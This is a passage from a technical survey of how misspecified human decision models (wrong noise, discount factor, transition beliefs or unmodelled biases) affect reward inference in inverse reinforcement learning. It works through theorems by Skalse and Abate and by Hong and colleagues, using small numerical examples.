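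One can find every harmless mismatch by listing the changes to a reward that make no difference under the standard and checking which of them alter the policies that f predicts.

### Results for the three decision models

| Assumed model | R_h has the right optimal policies if and only if | R_h has the right ranking if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
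| MCE | The demonstrator's policy is soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies as R* | The demonstrator is soft-optimal, with any α |
| Optimality | The demonstrator takes all the optimal actions and no others, so there is no mismatch | Never guaranteed, except with one state and two actions |

The Boltzmann-rational model is best at inferring optimal policies (Theorem 3.1). A learner using this model assumes that the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If that is true, the learner infers the right optimal policies, however odd the rest of the demonstrator's behaviour is.

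Suppose the diner orders curry 90% of the time and otherwise picks soup or liver at random, 5% each. With β = 1, the learner infers that curry is worth ln 18 ≈ 2.9 more than either soup or liver. It correctly identifies curry as the best dish but wrongly infers that soup and liver are equally good.

The condition that the demonstrator takes each action at least occasionally may be unnecessary, because Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat unobserved actions as rare.

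A soft-optimal demonstrator can fail the other half of the condition, because she may take a worse action most often. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while B gives 0 and leads to a choice of four worthless actions. With α = 1, she values B at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and takes it 60% of the time, so a Boltzmann-rational learner infers that B is better. Under the opposite mismatch, an MCE learner can infer that the most frequent action is worse even when it is the best, as in the earlier example with four worthless follow-ups.

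For the MCE model, it is therefore not enough that the best action is the most frequent. Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive way to restate the condition in the table, so they left it out of their theorems. They place the MCE model somewhere between the other two in robustness.

For the two noisy models, the only mismatch that preserves the full ranking for every possible reward is a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model or a wrong α in the MCE model (Theorems 3.2 and 3.4). This is because the transformations in Lemma 2.2 are shaping, redistribution and multiplication, and only multiplication changes the policies that either model predicts. Multiplying a reward by c multiplies Q* by c, which changes a Boltzmann-rational policy exactly as multiplying β by c would. In the MCE model, maximising cR + αH gives the same policy as maximising R + (α/c)H, so multiplying the reward by c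 has the same effect as dividing α by c.

This tolerance probably extends to many models that nobody has proposed yet. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that if a continuous decision model gives a reward and all its positive multiples the same policy, then it gives every reward the same policy. Scaling a reward down towards zero leaves its policy unchanged, so by continuity every reward must have the same policy as a reward of zero. In a useful continuous model, the policy must therefore depend on scale for at least some rewards, and errors of scale don't change the ranking.

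The optimality model has no such tolerance for error (Theorem 3.3). Optimal behaviour doesn't determine the ranking even when the model is correct, and the model leaves no room for error even if the goal is only to infer the optimal policies. Two rewards produce the same set of optimal actions exactly when they have the same optimal policies, so any departure from the predicted behaviour points to a reward with different optimal policies. If a demonstrator slips once in a thousand choices, a learner who takes the model literally must conclude that the slip was as good as the best action.

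### Noise that varies from state to state

The theorem on the ranking allows β to depend on the reward function as a whole but requires it to be the same in every state. Suppose a man chooses between tea and coffee each morning and between a book and television each evening, and neither choice affects anything later. Tea is worth 1 more to him than coffee, and the book is worth 1 more than television. He is alert in the morning, with β = 2, and tired in the evening, with β = 0.5, so he chooses tea on 88% of mornings and the book on 62% of evenings.

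A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 and 0.5. It gets both favourites right, so the inferred optimal policy is correct. But suppose he can have either tea and television or coffee and the book. Ignoring the discount between morning and evening, he is indifferent, while the learner infers that he prefers tea and television by 1.5. If he valued the book over television by between 1 and 4, the learner would rank the two days wrongly.

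People choose more carefully in some situations than in others, and a learner that ignores this will infer stronger preferences where they chose more carefully. An assistant can still use the inferred preferences to pick the best option within each situation, but not to decide what to give up in one situation for a gain in another.

### A wrong temperature everywhere

A β that is wrong by the same factor in every state preserves the ranking, yet *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a loss from it. The paper considers soft-optimal demonstrators and judges a learned reward by the policy that follows from it. It scores that policy on the MCE objective, with the learner's own α = 1/β. The loss caused by the mismatch satisfies

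loss ≤ C × (β_true/β_assumed − 1)²

where C depends on the true reward and on how sharply the soft-optimal policy responds to changes in it.

In the earlier tea example, the true gap was 0.5, but the learner inferred twice that because it assumed β = 1 when the true value was 2. It therefore recommends tea on 73% of mornings, while the best policy for the true gap with α = 1 is tea on 62%. The recommended policy achieves an objective of 0.948, compared with 0.974 for the best policy, a loss of 0.026. If the true β were 1.1, the mismatch would be a tenth as large and the loss would be 0.0003, about a hundredth as large.

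More demonstrations don't remove this loss. In the paper's full bound, they shrink the term for estimation error but leave the term for the mismatch unchanged.

The result is consistent with the theorem on rankings, because the loss comes from scoring the policy with the learner's mistaken α. Serving tea on 73% of mornings is optimal under the drinker's own α of 0.5. If entropy doesn't count, the inferred reward also leads to the right policy, which is always to serve tea. The loss matters only to someone with an independent reason to want the amount of randomness the learner assumed.

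The proof also covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, as long as one nearby reward explains her behaviour in every environment. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator usually fails this condition, because the value a soft-optimal learner attaches to extra options varies between environments.

The proof also requires the mismatch to be very small. With the 100 steps and inverse temperature of 20 used in the paper's experiments, and a reward whose identifiable part has length 1, the proof applies only if the true and assumed temperatures agree to within about 0.0005%. The tea example follows the same quadratic pattern at far larger mismatches, but the paper does not prove that the pattern holds there in general.

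### Measuring the size of an error

Both standards for a harmless error are all-or-nothing. Misjudging a trade-off between morning and evening fails the stricter standard, just as getting every preference backwards does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two rewards are.

The ordinary distance between two tables of numbers won't do. A reward and a large multiple of it can be as far apart as one likes, though they rank policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are almost the same numbers, though they rank policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance, which Joar Skalse, Lucy Farnik and others introduced, avoids both problems by standardising each reward before comparing them:

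1. Take all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution, and choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless its length is 0. Call the result s(R).
3. The distance between R₁ and R₂ is half the Euclidean distance between s(R₁) and s(R₂).

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes all policies equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that does not. For any other pair, the distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as "nearly orthogonal", but by their definition 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

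The distance also limits how much harm an inferred reward can do. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R_h ranks π₂ at least as high. The true reward lost is at most

U × (J*(best) − J*(worst)) × d(R*, R_h)

where J* is the expected total of the true reward, and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which at least one such replacement reaches. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, a more widely used distance, has neither, and it can put two rewards almost 1 apart when they differ only by redistribution.

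For the man who prefers tea in the morning and a book in the evening, the vectors of true gaps (1, 1) and inferred gaps (2, 0.5) are 31 degrees apart, so the STARC distance is 0.27. If his preferences were different but his pattern of alertness were the same, the distance would be at most 0.32.

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper generalises this calculation into a test. If f determines the ranking of policies when it is correct, then the reward inferred with f is within ε of the truth for demonstrators of type g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that never moves a reward by more than ε. The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore robust to the tired man's behaviour with ε = 0.32.

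In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate describe every t that meets this condition for ε below 0.5. It may combine any changes that preserve the ranking with one further change. The size of that change can be at most sin(2 arcsin ε), or about 2ε for small ε, times the length of the reward chosen in step 1. (The earlier paper gives about half this allowance, which does not match its definition of the distance.)

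Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the optimality model, because two rewards with the same optimal policies can be some distance apart. For small enough ε, that model isn't robust to any misspecification.

### A wrong discount factor

Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner will rarely assume exactly the right γ. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong γ can change the inferred optimal policies. Their 2024 paper shows that even a nearly right γ does not guarantee a nearly right reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

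Theorem 4 covers every decision model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including all three standard ones. If the demonstrator's γ differs at all from the assumed one, the model is not robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever γ one uses to compute the STARC distance. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect the next state, such as the man's mornings and evenings.

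Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism with three states. Imagine a traveller who can go from home to a city directly or by way of a village. Here are two possible rewards for her journey:

| | Direct route | Home to village | Village to city | Value of detour at γ = 0.9 | Value of detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| R₂ | 1 | 3.6 | −2.8 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

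Potential shaping with γ = 0.9 and Φ = 4 at the village turns R₁ into R₂. It adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on the way to the village and subtracts 4 on the way out. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel, and the detour beats the direct route by 0.08 under both rewards. At γ = 0.95 they don't cancel, and the direct route is better under R₂, though the detour is still better under R₁.

Suppose the traveller's γ is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.95. Her behaviour is the same under R₁ and R₂, so the learner infers in both cases that the detour is better. Judged at γ = 0.95, this conclusion is right if her reward is R₁ and wrong if it is R₂. Since her only choice is between the two routes, the wrong conclusion reverses the ranking of all policies, and the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward.

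The theorem's figure of 0.5 comes from the same argument. Wherever actions matter, each reward has a partner that produces the same behaviour at the demonstrator's γ but is at a distance close to 1 from it at any other γ. A learner that sees this behaviour must give the same answer for both rewards, and no answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both. Computing the distance with the demonstrator's γ doesn't help, because then rewards that the learner treats as interchangeable can be far apart.

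A smaller error in γ can do as much damage, but only with more extreme rewards. If Φ at the village is x instead of 4, the detour is worth

1.2γ − (γ − 0.9)x

At γ = 0.901, the order of the routes flips only when x is above 81. The traveller would have to gain about 73 on the first leg and lose about 80 on the second, which is far-fetched when each route is worth about 1. But a student who pays for a long degree, or an investor who builds a power station, weighs a large cost now against a large gain later. For them, a small error in γ can change whether the plan appears worthwhile.

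### Wrong beliefs about the environment

Theorem 5 is the equivalent result for transition probabilities. It covers every decision model whose predictions stay the same under redistribution, again including all three standard ones. If the learner assumes the wrong probabilities, even for a single action in a single state, the model is not robust for any ε below 0.5.

A coin toss shows why. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is indifferent to any bet with equal stakes, whether she would win or lose 1 or 1,000. Suppose a learner's model puts her chance of winning at 60%. Under that model, a bet with stakes of 1 is worth 0.2 and a bet with stakes of 1,000 is worth 200. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how far the learner's valuation is from the truth.

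Skalse and Abate also give an example in which a learner can't tell from demonstrations in one environment whether the reward would favour going left or right in another. A demonstrator moves around a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When she tries to go right, she goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

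A more elaborate decision model probably won't avoid this problem. Redistribution doesn't change Q*, so Skalse and Abate can extend the weaker, all-or-nothing form of the result to every model that computes behaviour from Q*, whatever biases it adds afterwards. Luca Viano and colleagues instead designed an algorithm to reduce the effect of wrong transition probabilities.

### Restricting the possible rewards

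These theorems are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. They don't give the size of a typical error or show how the error grows with the gap between predicted and actual behaviour. Joey Hong and colleagues have also studied the second question.

When γ or the transition probabilities are wrong, assuming that people have sensible rewards is not enough alone to rule out the bad pairs. Skalse and Abate point out that every true reward, including the sensible ones, has a misleading partner that a learner may pick instead. The assumption helps only if the true reward belongs to some restricted set and the learner always chooses from that same set. If the true reward belongs to the set with 95% probability, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability.

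Suppose the traveller is rewarded only on arriving in the city, and the learner assumes this restriction. The first leg of the detour then gives no reward, which rules out R₂. If her reward is R₁, a learner who assumes γ = 0.95 infers that arriving by way of the village is worth 1.14 instead of the true 1.2, but still ranks the routes correctly.

The learner can still rank the routes wrongly when they are nearly tied. If arriving by way of the village is worth between 1.05 and 1.11, she takes the direct route more often, and the learner infers that it is better, even though the detour is better at γ = 0.95. The STARC distance is again 1, because it ignores the size of a preference when there is only one choice. But acting on the inferred reward would lose less than 0.06 in value.

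For wrong transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate consider rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the outcome. No two rewards in this set differ by redistribution alone, so the proof of Theorem 5 no longer applies, but mistakes are still possible. Suppose an actor can take a steady job worth 1 or go to an audition that gives her a 20% chance of a role worth 10. Ignoring discounting, the audition is worth 2. A learner who believes her chance is only 10% infers that the role is worth 20, or that she enjoys auditions for their own sake. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann-rational model gets the ranking right within any restricted set only if wrong probabilities affect behaviour exactly as a wrong β would, which there is usually no reason to expect.

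To handle a wrong γ, Skalse and Abate suggest considering only reward functions that reward a single transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so the proof of Theorem 4 fails for them. Skalse and Abate explain that γ then no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true in deterministic environments, where the best policy is to reach the rewarded transition as soon as possible, but it can be false in stochastic ones.

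Suppose the only payoff is for opening a door. A shortcut reaches the door half of the time and otherwise leads nowhere, while a safe route always reaches it but takes four steps longer. Discounted to the time the shortcut would reach the door, the shortcut is worth 0.5 times the payoff and the safe route γ⁴ times. With a positive payoff, the safe route is better at γ = 0.9 (0.66 against 0.5) and worse at γ = 0.8 (0.41 against 0.5). If a demonstrator whose γ is 0.9 usually takes the safe route, a learner that assumes 0.8 can explain this only with a negative payoff, so it infers that she would rather not open the door.

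## Whether a small model error means a small reward error

Nobody expects a model of human decisions to be exactly right. The hope is that a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward, so that every improvement in the model also improves the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this hope is reasonable under fairly mild conditions. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous decision model can guarantee it. These conclusions are compatible because the two groups measure reward error differently.

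### Measuring both errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on its features. The learner chooses an estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and the reward error is the squared distance between θ̂ and the true θ*. Hong and colleagues use this distance rather than scoring the behaviour that the inferred reward leads to, because people infer rewards to use them in new environments, and some environment will magnify any disagreement, however small.

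They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true policy π* and the policy π̃ that the assumed model predicts:

KL = Σ_a π*(a|s) log( π*(a|s) / π̃(a|s) )

The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree, and it is large when the demonstrator often takes actions that have very low probability under the model. The tea drinker with a true gap of 0.5 and a true β of 2 has tea on 73% of mornings. A model with the true gap but β = 1 predicts tea on 62% of mornings, and the divergence is 0.026.

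The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible rewards. The average divergence is computed only for the true reward and weights each state by how often the demonstrator visits it. Hong and colleagues use the worst-case divergence for their negative result and the average for their positive one, which makes each result as strong as possible. They also assume that a single θ fits the data best, which avoids the ambiguity of rewards.

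### A nearly perfect model that fails

The negative result (the paper's Theorem 2) applies to any task with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any ε > 0, however small, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The squared error is at least about a quarter of the largest possible value. (The paper states a half, but no reward is that far from an estimate in the middle of the range.) Every action in the record is also the demonstrator's most likely one, so the theorem doesn't depend on a record full of unlikely actions.

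The proof starts from the recorded actions and picks a reward parameter θ* far from the learner's estimate. It then constructs a demonstrator who follows the assumed model exactly under every other reward, but under θ* gives extra probability to a very narrow interval around each recorded action. The learner's model does not include this extra probability, so the learner infers the same reward as before. Narrowing the intervals makes the divergence from the assumed model arbitrarily small.

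In the paper's example, the demonstrator picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). Low numbers pay best when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The real one fits that description except when θ is below 0.001, where she is a billion times too fond of a minute interval around one particular number. Suppose that number is 0.99 and the record contains nothing else. The learner infers a θ near 1, and the truth is near 0. (Hong and colleagues put the number at exactly 1, but there the reward is 0 for every θ below 1, and the example doesn't quite work.)

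For a divergence of 0.01, the interval must be narrower than a trillionth, and the demonstrator then chooses an action inside it about once in 2,000 choices. Such an action is her most likely one only in the sense that her probability density peaks there. The other 1,999 choices would show that θ is near 0, so more data would remove this error, and it is not structural bias. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it occurs in practice.

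With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the reward whose predicted policy has the smallest average divergence from the demonstrator's. The true reward gives a divergence below ε, so the inferred reward must give one no larger. The inferred reward can therefore be far from the true one only if the assumed model predicts almost the same behaviour for both.

### A bound on the reward error

Hong and colleagues' positive result (Theorem 3) rules this out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Fix a state and an action, and plot the log of the action's probability as θ varies. The condition requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)x² for some positive c. Then

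expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let x be the distance between θ̂ and θ*. Since θ̂ maximizes the average log-likelihood, its value at θ* is at least (c/2)x² lower. No model can have a higher average log-likelihood than the demonstrator's own policy, and the value at θ* is lower than that policy's by exactly the KL divergence. So (c/2)x² is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

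The published proof takes a different route and has a gap. It drops a term because a KL divergence can't be negative, but that term averages over actions taken under θ* while comparing probabilities under θ̂, so it isn't a KL divergence. The argument above avoids this problem and needs the condition only for the assumed model. With limited data, the theorem would still cover only model error, because Hong and colleagues define θ* as what the right model would infer from the same data.

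For the tea drinker, the bound is tight. Where the assumed model predicts tea with probability p, the curve's downward bend is p(1−p), which stays above 0.196 for gaps between 0.5 and 1. The bound on the squared error is therefore about 0.27, so the inferred gap can be off by at most 0.52, and the actual error is 0.5.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the learner allows larger rewards. At a gap of 10, p(1−p) is about 0.00005. If the learner allows gaps from −10 to 10, the bound on its error is 34, which is larger than the range's full width of 20. If the gap has no limit, no positive c works, so even the simplest Boltzmann-rational model meets the condition only when the rewards are bounded.

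Some models violate it more seriously. In general, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so θ = 1 and θ = 9 can't be told apart from this choice alone.

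The demonstrator's next move might distinguish them, but the proof above needs only the average over all her choices to bend downwards. For a soft-optimal learner whose reward is linear in its features, this average never bends upwards. With α = 1, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted average of V(s'). When these terms are added along the demonstrator's path, with discounting, every V cancels except the one at the start, leaving her total reward minus that V. Her total reward is linear in the weights. V is the most any policy can achieve on an objective linear in the weights. The maximum of many linear functions is convex, so V is convex and the difference is concave.

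It can still be flat in some directions. If a change in the weights amounts to potential shaping, behaviour stays the same and c is 0. The bound therefore applies only where the features allow no such change.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Two corollaries connect the divergence to particular human errors. Both assume the demonstrator is soft-optimal but plans with a mistaken model of the task.

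In Corollary 4 she has false beliefs about transition probabilities. People underestimate inertia, for instance, and overestimate their control over chance events. Let Δ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities she believes and those the learner assumes. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max in size,

average KL ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

In Corollary 5 she is myopic, with a discount factor γ* below the learner's γ̃:

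average KL ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

Both bounds shrink to 0 as the model error does, but they are very loose. In the paper's gridworlds, which have five actions, rewards from 0 to 3 and γ = 0.98, the first corollary gives a bound of 750 when Δ is 0.01. The divergence there can't exceed about 152 whatever the demonstrator believes, so the corollary is uninformative unless Δ is below about 0.002.

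Corollary 5 is consistent with the theorem that even a slightly wrong γ can leave the inferred reward far from the truth. That theorem relies on pairs of rewards that differ by potential shaping, which a positive c excludes. Those rewards must also be more extreme when the error in γ is smaller, and R_max limits how extreme they can be.

### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested how model error relates to reward error in three gridworlds, each with 8 × 4 cells, walls and lava. The demonstrator can head for a goal with reward θ = 3 or stop at a closer waypoint with reward 1. Each of her moves has a 30% chance of going in a different direction. The learner knows everything except θ, and searches for it among 64 values between 1 and 4.

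Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others were myopic and preferred the waypoint. The experimenters calculated exactly how often each demonstrator visited each state instead of drawing samples, so none of the errors came from sampling noise.

In all three gridworlds, the error in θ was small when the divergence was small, and it grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. Misjudging the slips raised the error faster in one gridworld than in the other two, but it also raised the divergence faster there.

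The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, a number from 0 to 1. It assumed that the demonstrations came from a near-optimal pilot, which the experimenters had trained with a standard entropy-regularised algorithm. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways or had stopped training early. Each test used 10,000 observations and ten repetitions.

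For the last test, ten people played a version with a few discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they travelled far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the players' trajectories, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated this clone as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that followed the clone with increasing probability and the near-optimal pilot otherwise. As that probability rose, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell. The result was similar when they kept the learner's model fixed and applied the mixing to the demonstrator instead.

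The design guarantees that mixing in more of the true policy never increases the KL divergence, so only the fall in the reward error is a finding. Researchers would not improve a real model this way, and their models might approach the true policy less directly. The clone is also an average of ten players and may not resemble any of them.

A broader limitation is that all these tasks have a single unknown number in a fixed range, so the inferred θ could be off by at most 2 in the gridworlds and 1 in Lunar Lander. The inferred reward also could not differ from the true one by potential shaping. The gridworld tests measured the distance between θ̂ and θ*, but someone acting on the result would need to know whether a planner using θ̂ would choose the goal or the waypoint.

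### Why no continuous model is safe

Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and measure the error by STARC distance, where 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. They call a true model g a δ-perturbation of the assumed model f if the two models' policies differ by at most δ for every reward. They call f ε-robust to such perturbations if the inferred reward is within ε of the true one whenever g is a δ-perturbation of f and produces only policies that f can also produce.

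Their Theorem 2 shows that robustness depends only on the model f. The model is robust exactly when it *separates* rewards, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart.

Separation is enough because the learner chooses R_h so that f(R_h) equals the observed policy g(R*), which is within δ of f(R*). R_h and R* therefore can't be more than ε apart. Separation is also necessary. If f does not separate rewards, there are two rewards, R₁ and R₂, that are more than ε apart but whose policies under f are within δ of each other. A demonstrator could then follow f except that she behaves under R₁ as f predicts for R₂, and under R₂ as f predicts for R₁. Her behavior is a δ-perturbation of f, and the learner mistakes each reward for the other.

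Theorem 3 shows that no continuous model separates rewards, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. For example, a Boltzmann-rational drinker with β = 1 has tea on 50.25% of mornings if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, and on 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less. These two rewards rank the drinks in opposite orders, so they are as far apart as two rewards can be under STARC, but the behaviour barely differs. Shrinking the preference further makes the difference in behaviour as small as one likes. Any continuous model has this problem, since nearly equal tables of rewards must give nearly equal policies.

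Skalse and Abate show that excluding tiny rewards by setting a minimum size for the reward table isn't enough. Suppose a student very slightly prefers the library to home. Adding the potential shaping from the earlier example puts large numbers in the table. Reversing the student's preference while keeping the shaping then barely changes those numbers, but it reverses the ranking of policies.

For the two noisy models, it does work to limit a different quantity, the length of what remains of the reward after removing all shaping and redistribution, as in the first step of the STARC calculation. If this length must lie between two positive limits, any two allowed rewards more than ε apart produce different policies. The set of such pairs is closed and bounded, so by continuity the difference between their policies can't get arbitrarily close to 0, and some positive δ works. For example, if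 the rewards for tea and coffee differ by at least 0.5, the model predicts tea on at least 62% or at most 38% of mornings. Reversing the preference would take a perturbation of about 24 percentage points.

The upper limit is necessary because a demonstrator with very strong preferences almost never makes a mistake, so we can learn little from her behaviour about their relative strength. For example, a man who gains 10 from his preferred drink in the morning and 20 from his preferred pastime in the evening behaves almost exactly like one who gains 20 and 10 respectively, although the two rewards are 0.32 apart.

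### How much the counterexamples matter

The problem in Theorem 3 arises only when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent about everything. Suppose the tea drinker also values a book over television by 1 each evening. Reversing her preference of 0.01 for tea then changes the whole reward by a STARC distance of 0.01. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their counterexample is close to a reward of zero, and that assumptions about the true reward could exclude it. They point out that such assumptions can't exclude the counterexamples for wrong discount factors and transition probabilities, because every reward there has a misleading partner.

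The demonstrator in the proof is also contrived, because she swaps her behaviour under exactly two rewards. But ordinary biases can have the same effect on weak preferences. If habit leads someone to drink coffee instead of tea one morning in a hundred, a learner that doesn't model the habit will infer a preference for coffee whenever the true preference for tea is smaller than 0.04.

Skalse and Abate object to the stability result on three grounds: the distance it uses between parameters can mislead, a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and largely unexamined. The first objection is right, because the distance can overstate or understate how much a reward error matters. It overstates the error when the assumed β is ten times too small, which makes every inferred weight ten times too large but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

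The traveller whose two routes are nearly tied is an example in the other direction. If arriving by way of the village is worth 1.1 to her, the learner with the wrong γ infers 1.04. The parameter error is small, but the STARC distance is 1 because the order of the routes flips. Someone who will use the reward for many decisions of this size needs to know the actual loss, which neither distance gives without the scale of the true reward.

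Hong and colleagues agree that their uniqueness assumption is strong, and suggest studying classes of equivalent rewards instead. They also warn that anyone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could make "catastrophically bad" inferences without knowing it. The concavity argument above partly answers the third objection for soft-optimal learners with linear rewards, but someone still has to check that c isn't close to 0 for the features in use.

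Bayesian statisticians have had a similar dispute. In 2015 Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and in 2020 Björn Sprungk showed that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

The stability result is a good reason to improve the decision model when a task has a few well-chosen features and capped weights. It does not justify trusting a full table of rewards fitted without such restrictions, for which the theorems of Skalse and Abate rule out a general guarantee. In both cases, strong preferences are safer to infer than weak ones. If a demonstrator chooses one option 90% of the time, a model whose predictions are off by a few percentage points will rarely reverse the inferred preference in a one-off choice.

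Small divergences can still distort the inferred reward in sequential tasks. In the earlier example, an MCE learner undervalues action B relative to action A because worthless options follow B. With two such options, the model's divergence from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at that choice is 0.04, and the inferred advantage of B falls from 1 to 0.31. With four, the divergence is 0.15, and the learner infers that A is better. This bias comes from the difference between two standard models, not from an adversarially chosen error.

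Other evidence on natural errors is mixed. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several human biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. Freedman and colleagues found that some wrong lists of options do much more harm than others, and that the most extreme ones push the robot strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. A designer who tested only a few typical cases could easily miss them.

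## Modelling known human biases explicitly

The most direct way to correct a wrong decision model is to add the missing bias to it. If people misjudge how a vehicle handles, the assumed model should plan with the same misjudgement. The learner seldom knows how strong the bias is, so it treats the strength b as another unknown and infers it together with the reward:

P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

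The first factor comes from the decision model, and the other two are prior beliefs. If the model of the human's bias is right, the true reward is among those that fit the record, and the structural bias is gone. But several combinations of reward and bias may fit equally well.

### Where each bias enters the Bellman equation

*Human irrationality* expresses a range of biases from psychology as changes to a single formula. A rational person finds the value of each state by repeating the update

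V(s) ← max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) ( r(s,a,s') + γV(s') )

until the values settle. Most of the biases below come from that paper. The rows on false beliefs and limited attention follow the same pattern.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Myopia | γ is smaller, or the person repeats the update only h times and so ignores anything more than h steps away |
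| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |
| Illusion of control | P^n, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P |
| Optimism | P × exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled to sum to 1, replaces P |
| False beliefs | The probabilities the person believes in replace P |
| Loss aversion | log(1 + r) replaces a gain r, and −c log(1 + \|r\|) replaces a loss |
| Caring only about the best moment | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV |
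| Limited attention | Objects the person ignores disappear from both r and P |

For example, if a step goes the intended way 80% of the time, a person with an illusion of control of n = 2 plans as if it did so 94% of the time.

A learner that ignores loss aversion can infer the wrong reward. In the earlier bet, a demonstrator can win 3 or lose 3 on a fair coin, or take 0 for certain. If she feels losses twice as strongly as gains (c = 2), the bet is worth −0.69 to her, and with β = 1 she accepts it a third of the time. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the two outcomes average −0.69, but a learner given c correctly infers that they average 0.

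### What a known bias reveals

*Human irrationality* measured the effect of such errors using simulated demonstrators with known rewards. The first tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, where each action led to one of two states at random. Three states each gave one of four reward levels, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

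One learner was given the demonstrator's bias and its strength, while another always modelled the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The gap in performance between the two learners was much larger than the differences between biases, both in random environments and in a driving simulation. In some cases the second learner would have done better by ignoring the demonstrator's behaviour and keeping its prior.

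A grid world with ice and holes shows how this happens. A small reward lies near the demonstrator and a larger one further away. A myopic demonstrator who looks only four steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward, so she goes for the small one. The Boltzmann-rational learner assumes that she compared the two, and infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one. Suppose that the episode ends at the first reward, that γ is 0.99, and that the far reward takes four more steps to reach. A rational person would then choose the near reward only if it were at least 96% as large. If the true values are 1 and 4, the learner's estimate is badly wrong. A learner that models the myopia correctly infers only that the near reward is worth having.

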